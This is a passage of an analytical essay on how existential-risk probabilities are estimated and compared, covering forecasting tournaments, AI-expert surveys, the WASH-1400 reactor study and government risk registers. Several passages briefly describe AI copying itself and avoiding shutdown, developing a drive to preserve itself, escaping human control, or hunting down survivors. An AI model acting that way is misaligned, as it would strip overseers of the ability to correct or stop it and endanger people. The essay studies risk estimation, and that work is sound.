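| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |

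AI ranks below both nuclear weapons and natural causes as a likely cause of human extinction by 2030, but it ranks first for extinction by 2050. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, nuclear weapons rank above AI at every date.

The reversal happens because the superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe much more likely to kill everyone than one caused by nuclear weapons or disease. Dividing their extinction figure for 2100 by their catastrophe figure gives a rough estimate of the chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction, which is 18 per cent for AI, 2 per cent for nuclear weapons and less than 1 per cent for disease. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) suggests that this may be because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors, whereas people in bunkers or on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war.

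The experts' probability of extinction from nuclear weapons was 7 per cent of their probability of a nuclear catastrophe. Their probability of catastrophe was twice that of the superforecasters, and their probability of extinction was more than seven times as high. The institute takes the larger gap on extinction as a sign that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of war. Participants also disagreed about the base rate. Most started from zero, because no nuclear attack has killed a tenth of humanity, while others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team reported that this choice could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

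The superforecasters roughly agree with Ord about the ratio of nuclear to natural risk, though not about the levels. Hadshar says they also agree with him about the ratios involving AI, but Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is only 5 times theirs. Ord also puts the risk from engineered pandemics far above that from nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters put it at about a seventh of the nuclear risk.

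### What agreement about the order is worth

Both groups ranked AI first, and their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached it independently. Suppose a group has an 80 per cent chance of ranking AI first if AI is the largest risk, and a 40 per cent chance if it is not. One group's ranking then doubles the odds that AI is the largest risk, and the same ranking from a second, independent group doubles them again. If the second group took its ranking from the same articles as the first, its answer adds no evidence.

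The tournament was closer to the second case, because participants read one another's arguments for months and few people have published estimates for them to draw on. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes how a prominent person's rough guess can become the accepted figure as others adjust their answers towards it. Films about killer machines may also make an AI disaster easier to imagine, but popular culture alone probably doesn't explain the result, because members of the public in a separate survey gave AI and nuclear weapons the same median estimate, 2 per cent.

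A bias that applies to every risk affects a ranking less than it affects the estimates behind it. Someone who thinks civilisation is fragile will tend to give higher estimates for every risk, but much of that effect disappears when we compare that person's estimates with each other. A bias that affects only the AI estimate will remain in the comparison.

The reciprocal scores might help to choose between the levels. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 per cent among the fifth of superforecasters with the best scores, and 0.24 per cent among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people). Both medians are well below those of the full groups, and the experts' median is less than three times the superforecasters', compared with eight times in the full groups.

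Hadshar reports some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate about the near future, but nobody knows whether this holds for the distant future. The superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other, but no better at predicting the experts' forecasts.

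*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. These participants also made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The researchers think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong. This is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of the highest estimates, though people who misjudge others' views on AI may still be right about the risk.

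### Why discussion changed few minds

The organisers hoped that experts and superforecasters would persuade each other, and offered money for persuasive arguments, but hardly anyone had changed their views after four months.

The discussions may have been too shallow. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted by Astral Codex Ten, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought the debate was spread over too many questions. Another participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply.

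The disagreement was also not mainly about whether advanced AI will arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, which it defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent, and the experts' rose from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times before the assumption.

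*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a smaller project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. The participants were eleven "concerned" people, all experts in the field, and eleven "sceptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the members of the concerned group.

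Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 per cent to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 per cent to 0.12 per cent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of the language model GPT-4.

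The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the large gap between the two groups does not measure how far experts in general differ. The project is more useful for showing that the groups had not simply misunderstood each other. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

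Different expectations about the next few years did not explain much of the disagreement either. The groups searched for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director explains that the sceptics saw only about a 1 per cent chance of such a finding. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent, still far below the other group's.

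The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed much more about timing. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the mental work in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. Comparing only their risk estimates for this century therefore overstates how much they disagree about AI in the long run.

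The two groups also started from different reference classes. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group noted that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Both generalisations draw on real history, but finding more examples of either would not show which one applies to AI. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, like Carlsmith's.

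### How accurate the forecasters have been

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares those answers with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

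Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

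AI progress surprised both groups. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved. The first three results are scores on standard tests.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
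| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Rapid progress in language models probably explains all four results, so they are far from independent. Together they favour the experts' forecasts by much less than the factor of about 65 that would apply if they were independent.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts had also expected faster change than the superforecasters in AI, where they were more accurate. Their better results on AI may therefore partly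 reflect a general tendency to expect rapid progress.

The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy correlated with their views about long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The participants who were most accurate on near-term questions gave estimates of extinction risk that were no lower or higher than anyone else's, which weakens arguments from track record on both sides. The superforecasters' past success is often cited in support of their 0.38 per cent, but it counts only if people who forecast the near future well also judge extinction risk better. If the most accurate participants had agreed on a low estimate, that would have been some reason to trust it. The experts' better forecasts of AI test scores are no reason to trust their 3 per cent either, because an AI expert can foresee that a model will pass an exam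 without having any special insight into whether a later model could kill everyone.

The result does not show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run questions. Thirty-eight questions give an imprecise measure of skill, which pushes any correlation towards zero, and nearly all the participants were much better forecasters than the public. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent. Even then, forecasts of 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent will score almost the same if the event does not happen.

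### How the form of a question changes the answer

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose answers titotal quotes from the tournament report. Asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the organisers gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

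Changing the form of the question lowered the estimate of total risk by a factor of 750,000 and the estimate of risk from AI by a factor of 600,000. At least one version must therefore have produced wildly wrong answers. Yet AI's share of the total hardly changed, going from two-fifths in the first version to half in the second.

titotal blames anchoring, the tendency to give an answer close to a number one has just seen. The lightning example would pull answers down. Asking for a percentage may push them up, because in everyday life people seldom use percentages below 1. He also describes a mistaken kind of modesty. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes may say there is a 5 per cent chance that Yellowstone will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, because being 99 per cent sure that it won't would seem arrogant. Geologists put the chance at about 1 in 14,000.

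The organisers changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so their test cannot show which mattered more. They also tested only members of the public. An employee of the institute, replying to comments on its announcement, thought experts and superforecasters would be less affected, since most of the experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. A reader replied that even an effect a thousand times weaker could greatly change their estimates. The institute's research director told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't yet know how to obtain good forecasts of very unlikely events.

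Professional forecasters have trouble with small probabilities. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that 7 of 163 participants put the probability of extinction from AI at exactly zero, and 10 of 161 did so for nuclear weapons. Taken literally, a probability of zero means that no evidence could change their minds. titotal reports that AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction within the next few years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

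### Surveys of AI experts

Surveys can reach many more experts than tournaments, but respondents spend much less time on each question. The research group AI Impacts runs the largest surveys, which question thousands of researchers who have published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40 per cent of respondents to an earlier round put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI progress above 10 per cent.

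Severin Field's own survey was about the reasons behind such views. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry and about a tenth were AI safety researchers. Because only 10 per cent replied, people with strong feelings about the subject could easily be overrepresented.

The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements. About 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, so agreement with the first tells us little about how probable a respondent thinks a catastrophe is. Field did not ask for probabilities, so his results cannot be compared with those in Ord's table.

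Field found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw future AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and others saw it as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. Respondents who worried least tended to know least about AI safety research. Sixty-three per cent of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, which underlies Carlsmith's scenario. Field concludes that explaining such concepts better would help the debate. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the correlation doesn't show that learning the concepts would make the others more concerned.

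The choice of sample can affect a survey's results more than anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of people who attended a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The 89 people who answered both before and after the talk gave a median probability of 70 per cent afterwards for existential risk from advanced AI, more than 20 times the tournament experts' figure for extinction. Part of the difference comes from the question, which covered severe loss of human control as well as extinction and assumed that AI development would continue unimpeded. But most people who attend such a talk are probably already interested in the danger, and these respondents had just heard about it.

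## Official comparisons of unlike hazards

Governments also have to compare hazards for which the evidence is very different. In the early 1970s, American officials wanted to know how dangerous nuclear power stations were compared with fires, air crashes and natural disasters. Some hoped the comparison would prove reactors safe, according to a later history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. No commercial reactor in the United States had released a significant amount of radioactivity, so there were no such accidents to count. A team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen instead calculated the risk and published it in the Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400.

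### Reactors beside meteorites

Charts in the study's executive summary plot the yearly frequency of events that kill at least a given number of people against that number. One curve is for 100 reactors, the number the team expected to be running by about 1980. The summary also gives some of the figures in a table.

| Event in the United States | At least 100 deaths | At least 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
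| Air crash | once in 2 years | once in 2,000 years |
| Fire | once in 7 years | once in 200 years |
| Hurricane | once in 5 years | once in 25 years |
| Earthquake | once in 20 years | once in 50 years |
| Meteorite impact | once in 100,000 years | once in 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at one of 100 reactors | once in 100,000 years | once in 1,000,000 years |

The team took many of these figures from historical records. But neither a meteorite nor a reactor had killed 100 people in the country, so it calculated the figures in the last two rows. The team concluded that other events were about 10,000 times as likely as reactor accidents to kill large numbers of people. It estimated an individual's annual chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a road accident.

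### How the team calculated the reactor curve

The main danger was a core melt, in which the fuel overheats, melts and releases its radioactivity. The team worked out how one could happen using event trees, which start with a single failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branch according to whether each safety system then works. To find the probability that a safety system fails, the team used fault trees, which work backwards from the failure to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Engineers had records of how often pumps, pipes and valves break, but none of a whole emergency cooling system failing.

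The team added up the branches that ended in a core melt and got a probability of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or about 1 in 200 per year for 100 reactors. It then combined different release sizes, weather conditions and numbers of people nearby in 140,000 ways. In the calculation, most core melts kill nobody soon afterwards. An accident that kills at least 1,000 people has a probability of 1 in 100 million per reactor per year, so about 1 in 5,000 core melts leads to one.

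Experience could test very little of this. American reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, which is compatible with a rate of up to 1.5 per cent per reactor per year, 300 times the calculated rate.

According to notes under the charts, the reactor probabilities could be 5 times too high or too low. For the largest recorded disasters of other kinds, the probability could be anywhere from 20 times lower to 5 times higher than charted. Taken at face value, these ranges imply that the team knew the probability of an accident nobody had seen more precisely than the frequency of disasters that had happened.

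The charts also count only people who die soon after an accident. For an accident with a probability of 1 in a million per reactor per year, the calculated toll is fewer than 10 early deaths but 170 extra cancers a year, most of them spread over a few decades. The team explained in a footnote that it had no similar long-term figures for other disasters. That is a fair reason for leaving cancers out, but delayed deaths are a much larger share of the harm from radiation than from an air crash.

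### What the Lewis review objected to

Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the commission about his misgivings, especially about the executive summary, and in 1977 the commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the calculated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margin of error was too narrow.

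One reason was the treatment of common-cause failures, in which a single event such as a fire or an earthquake disables several parts at once. The reviewers' main example concerns control rods, which shut a reactor down. The team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail, and knew that a single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, the probability for all three is 1 in 10,000 cubed, or one in a trillion. If one failure in every hundred affects all the rods, the probability is one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures:

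$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}$$

The geometric mean is one in a billion. The ordinary average would be about 1 in 2 million, 500 times as high. The reviewers saw no reason to give any weight to the first model, which they considered absurdly optimistic, and wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". Bates's low figure for AI risk also depends on using a geometric mean rather than an ordinary average.

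A large error in the estimate for one component does not necessarily produce an equally large error in the estimate for the whole system. Engineers in Germany once found the shutdown system of an American-designed reactor out of order during a test. From that single case in 659 reactor-years, the reviewers calculated that such a system would fail about 6 of every 100,000 times it was needed, which is only four to five times the study's estimate.

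The reviewers had other reasons to distrust the margin of error. The team had examined two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without allowing for differences between the reactors. It had also defended fault trees by showing that 50 predicted failure rates were within a factor of 4 of the observed rates, but the successful predictions were for simple devices such as meters and switches. The reviewers also did not accept that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

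Some of the study's errors made reactors look too dangerous. It mostly left out the staff's ability to improvise, which saved the reactor during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* that the study's results were probably too pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than 4. Lewis and colleagues thought nobody could yet tell whether the errors in one direction outweighed those in the other.

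They criticized the executive summary more harshly, calling it a soothing document for the public and a poor guide to the study. Earlier critics had asked the team to correct the marks on the charts that show where recorded experience ends and extrapolation begins. Others had asked the team to change the label "fatalities" to "early fatalities". The team made neither change.

### The withdrawal, and what survived

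The commission praised the study when it came out as an "objective and meaningful estimate" of the risk. In January 1979 the commission's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement that withdrew all endorsement of the executive summary. The commission also said it no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable.

It told its staff that any comparison of reactor risks with other hazards must show the wide uncertainty in the reactor figures and point out how hard it is to be confident in an estimate far below anything experience can confirm. It did not forbid such comparisons or say that reactors were more dangerous than the study had claimed.

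Lewis and colleagues called event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the commission to use them more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that these methods could ever establish a core-melt probability well below the limit set by experience. The reviewers also accepted expert opinion as an input for single steps, provided the experts had experience of similar events. They compared such experts to people who bet on horses, whose odds match race results remarkably well over the long run. They advised extra caution where there was no experience at all, as with the bursting of the main pressure vessel.

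The commission allowed its staff to use the study to rank accident sequences within a reactor where the data were good enough. Such a ranking is more reliable than a comparison with meteorites because the sequences share some errors. If the failure rate for pumps is three times too low, the estimate for every sequence that requires one pump to fail is also three times too low. The error doesn't change the order of those sequences, but it makes each look three times less likely relative to a meteorite strike.

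The study had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed much of the risk, and the reviewers complained that the commission had not changed its priorities to match. Ten weeks after the policy statement, a stuck valve and operator errors led to a partial core melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which supports the study's list of likely causes. At the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in 659 reactor-years was about 3 per cent, so the accident counts against the calculated probability, though a single event cannot show how wrong it was.

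The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later published an updated assessment of five plants. The commission says that the method, which engineers now call probabilistic risk assessment, "plays a major role" in its regulation.

### RAND's assessment for the US government

Congress asked for a much broader comparison in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, and the research organisation RAND carried it out. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers the six hazards Congress named. A summary by the think tank AEI lists them as AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics (natural or engineered) and supervolcanoes.

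The Act sets a low threshold, covering threats that could destroy critical infrastructure or significantly harm civilisation as well as those that could cause extinction. RAND's results are therefore not directly comparable with Ord's table.

Willis and colleagues concluded that overall global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably rise further over the next decade. They did not expect an increase from asteroids, comets or supervolcanoes, so the rise must come from the other four hazards. It takes less evidence to judge whether a risk is rising than to judge how large it is. For example, someone can have good reason to think that new technology is making engineered pandemics more likely without knowing whether the probability is 1 in 30 or 1 in 3,000.

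According to the findings, reproduced in *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*, understanding of likelihood and consequences also varies widely from one hazard to another. RAND therefore recommends that the government draw up plans where an assessment is backed by adequate evidence, and fund research to reduce the uncertainty. Weak evidence thus changes what the government should do about a hazard, but not the hazard's ranking.

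### Likelihood and confidence on separate scales

The UK government's National Risk Register gives each hazard a likelihood score from 1 to 5. In the 2025 edition, the lowest score means a probability below 0.2 per cent and the highest a probability above 25 per cent. The probability is for a "reasonable worst-case scenario" within five years, or within two years for malicious acts such as terrorism. Because these periods are short, assessors don't have to guess about distant technology, but having two different periods complicates comparisons. A 5 per cent probability is about 1 per cent a year for a flood and 2.5 per cent a year for an attack.

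The scale is also too coarse at the bottom for existential risks. If the risks Ord estimates were spread evenly across the century, which he does not believe, an engineered pandemic at 1 in 30 would have a probability of about 0.17 per cent in five years and get the lowest score, the same as an asteroid impact at 1 in 1,000,000. AI at 1 in 10 would score one point higher. Readers also cannot tell from a score of 1 alone whether it is based on telescope surveys or a committee's opinion.

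The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for the world's governments, uses one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1 per cent. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how good and how consistent the evidence is. The panel's guidance allows authors to give a probability without a confidence level only when confidence is high or very high.

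In its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projects that sea level will likely rise by between 0.63 and 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions are very high. It has medium confidence in this range. The panel adds that it cannot rule out a rise of nearly 2 metres, because nobody understands well enough how ice sheets might collapse. It has low confidence in this projection and attaches no probability to it. A single figure, such as 3 per cent, would have hidden that the panel does not know how probable the larger rise is.

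The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes a similar approach to loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control and people have no clear way to regain it. It describes the disagreement among experts about how likely this is, but gives no probability of its own. This reflects the evidence accurately, but an official dividing a budget between AI and pandemics cannot use it to rank the two risks.

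If an official plotted Ord's figures for asteroids and AI on a chart like the one in WASH-1400, it would show AI as 100,000 times more likely to cause an existential catastrophe, but not that the asteroid figure rests on counted objects and the AI figure on a philosopher's judgement. The IPCC's terms would make that difference plain. An extinction-level impact this century would be rated exceptionally unlikely, with high confidence, while AI would have low confidence and probably no likelihood term. But "exceptionally unlikely" covers everything from zero to 1 in 100, so the rating would leave out most of what astronomers know about the size of the asteroid risk. Printing the estimate, its range and a separate grade for the evidence would convey both the size of each risk and the strength of the evidence, and is close to what the commission demanded of its staff in 1979.

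## Whether an impact rate and a judgement about AI can share one scale

People disagree about whether Ord's 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids and his 1 in 10 for AI measure the same thing. Many philosophers and forecasters think they do, because any probability that someone acts on is a degree of belief, whatever evidence lies behind it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such figures as grounds for public policy, though they don't object to them in research or private decisions. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a February 2026 essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues on more technical grounds that the figure for AI mostly reflects the assumptions a person starts with, and that more evidence won't necessarily change that.

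### The case for giving a number

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that it would be "almost irresponsible" to write a book about these risks and describe them only in words. A reader who learns that a risk is "serious" can't tell whether Ord means one in a million, which is still enough to make people wear a seat belt on the way to the shops, or something far higher. Even his asteroid figure is partly his own judgement, so on this view his figures for asteroids and AI are both credences, though the asteroid figure relies more on telescope observations.

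Carlsmith gives figures for a similar reason. He thinks a rough number communicates his best guess better than a phrase such as "significant risk", and makes it easier for others to disagree with him productively. He adds that what people do about the future often expresses a "bet" on it, even if they never make a forecast. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent a disaster and would cost 1 per cent as much as the disaster. A government that weighs only costs and benefits and rejects the precaution is acting as if the disaster had less than a 1 per cent chance of happening.

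The government's choice shows only that its estimate is below 1 per cent, which could mean 0.9 per cent or one in a billion. A real government may also have other reasons for refusing, such as respect for people's rights. Having to act therefore doesn't require a credence as exact as 1 in 10.

If both figures are credences, the same arithmetic applies to both. In *The Precipice*, Ord remarks that a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at 1 in 100 is not so far from his own 1 in 10, because it would take fairly little evidence to move from one to the other. The odds would have to rise from 1:99 to 1:9, which requires evidence that is 11 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Raising the asteroid figure to 1 in 10 would require evidence about 111,000 times as likely. Astronomers sometimes get very strong evidence quickly. In February 2025, less than a week of observations cut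 the odds that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth by a factor of about 800.

Stating probabilities as numbers can also expose contradictions. Suppose someone puts the existential risk from AI at 1 in a million, gives a 1 per cent chance that criminals will use AI to black out a large country, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate to 1 in 1,000. These answers are inconsistent, because a 1 per cent chance of a 1 in 1,000 risk alone contributes 1 in 100,000, ten times her total. If she had said only that the risk was tiny and that an attack would worry her, the mistake would have gone unnoticed.

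Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, answers the complaint that figures for AI have no objective basis with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches, and nobody had run large trials that could decide between them. Price argues that imprecise and contested expert probabilities are normal in risk management, and that people have to work with them whenever they can't avoid a choice, since doing nothing is also a choice. He considers the difference between *Challenger* and AI a matter of degree.

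The difference of degree is large, though. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, two of which ended in the loss of the crew. At 1 in 100,000 per launch, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million, while at 1 in 100 it would have been about 40 per cent. The flight record therefore makes it possible to choose between the two estimates, but no such record could do this for estimates of human extinction.

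Some critics would still prefer words. *The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk*, a blog post by an Alzheimer's researcher, argues that a number implies a certainty nobody has. In his own field, the blogger might discard an apparent link between a gene variant and the disease if the variant is extremely rare. But a geneticist can wait for more data, which a government facing a deadline often can't do. He also complains that Ord puts the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at 10 to 50 per cent without explaining where the range comes from, or whether the middle is more likely than the ends. That complaint is fair, but it applies equally to risks described in words. Ord defends numbers on the grounds that a phrase like "grave risk" could mean anything from 1 to 99 per cent. The blogger replies that this may be about as precise as the evidence allows. If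 so, it would still be better to write "1 to 99 per cent", because readers could then see how uncertain the estimate is, which they can't tell from "grave".

People can misunderstand each other even when they use precise numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15 per cent. They would call someone an optimist only if that person's figure were about a thousand times lower. Readers may also stick too closely to a published number, as Aird fears they will with Ord's.

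Using numbers also makes one kind of weak argument easier to make. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* criticises the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell for arguing that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. Its objection is that such arguments give a doubtful claim a substantial probability without offering much new evidence for it. Even a probability as small as 1 per cent is 10,000 times Ord's figure of one in a million for asteroids, so anyone who chooses the higher number needs a reason.

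### Whether such figures can justify public policy

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object to how governments might use them. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on the open release of AI models, which would stop companies from publishing models for anyone to download and modify. Officials would have to explain to the people and companies harmed by the ban why the danger justifies it, and they can't do that if a forecaster has given them only a number and no explanation.

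A record of similar cases can justify a probability estimate. An insurer can justify a premium by pointing to past accidents among similar drivers, and the choice of data might change the estimate by 20 per cent or so. Similar cases are harder to choose for political events. When a Greek exit from the euro seemed possible in 2015, a forecaster could have compared it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor take this example from Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to estimate how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

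Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this difference is "a matter of degree, not kind", since there is never a uniquely correct reference class. Their argument is therefore that the AI figures fall below a standard of justification, and that standard has to be specified. They don't give a general rule, but they think the standard should be higher when a policy imposes large burdens and when those burdens fall unevenly.

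A tested theory could also justify a probability estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroids as an exception among existential risks because counts of impacts and tested physics support the estimate. For AI, some researchers have tried to predict how much computation a human-level system would need by assuming that it needs about as much as the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach far shakier than the asteroid models, and it doesn't address loss of control. But the impact counts and physics support only part of the asteroid estimate, because the chance that people would survive a large impact is also a judgement.

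### What a forecasting record can reveal

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record is almost no guide to how well they judge very unlikely events, so a good record does little to support an estimate of such an event that the forecaster can't explain. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, answering questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1 per cent for any event less likely than that.

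They find that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of beating G on the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. On the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, F would need about a trillion. They conclude that nobody could detect G's fault in practice.

The numbers are this large because F and G answer different sets of questions. Some questions are close to coin tosses, on which even a perfect forecaster often scores badly, and others are nearly certain. F's advantage is so small that luck in drawing easier questions can outweigh it for a very long time. But forecasters in a tournament often answer the same questions, and on those F and G would get identical scores 99 per cent of the time.

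What follows is the present author's own calculation for that case, using the logarithmic score. When an event has a true probability *p* below 1 per cent, F's expected lead on the question is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{0.01} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.99}$$

Averaged over all the questions, including the 99 per cent on which the lead is zero, this comes to about 0.000025. The variance of the lead is about 0.000025 as well. After *N* questions, F's expected total lead is therefore 0.000025*N*, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of that number. F has roughly a 95 per cent chance of being ahead once the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations:

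$$0.000025N = 1.645\sqrt{0.000025N}, \qquad N \approx 108{,}000$$

So the test needs roughly 100,000 questions instead of a hundred million, and only about 1,000 of them concern events with probabilities below 1 per cent. The Brier score needs a similar number. The result is approximate because only about five of those 1,000 events would happen, too few for a bell curve to describe the total well. The other 99,000 questions make no difference, so a forecasting site could look for the fault directly by asking about 1,000 unlikely events.

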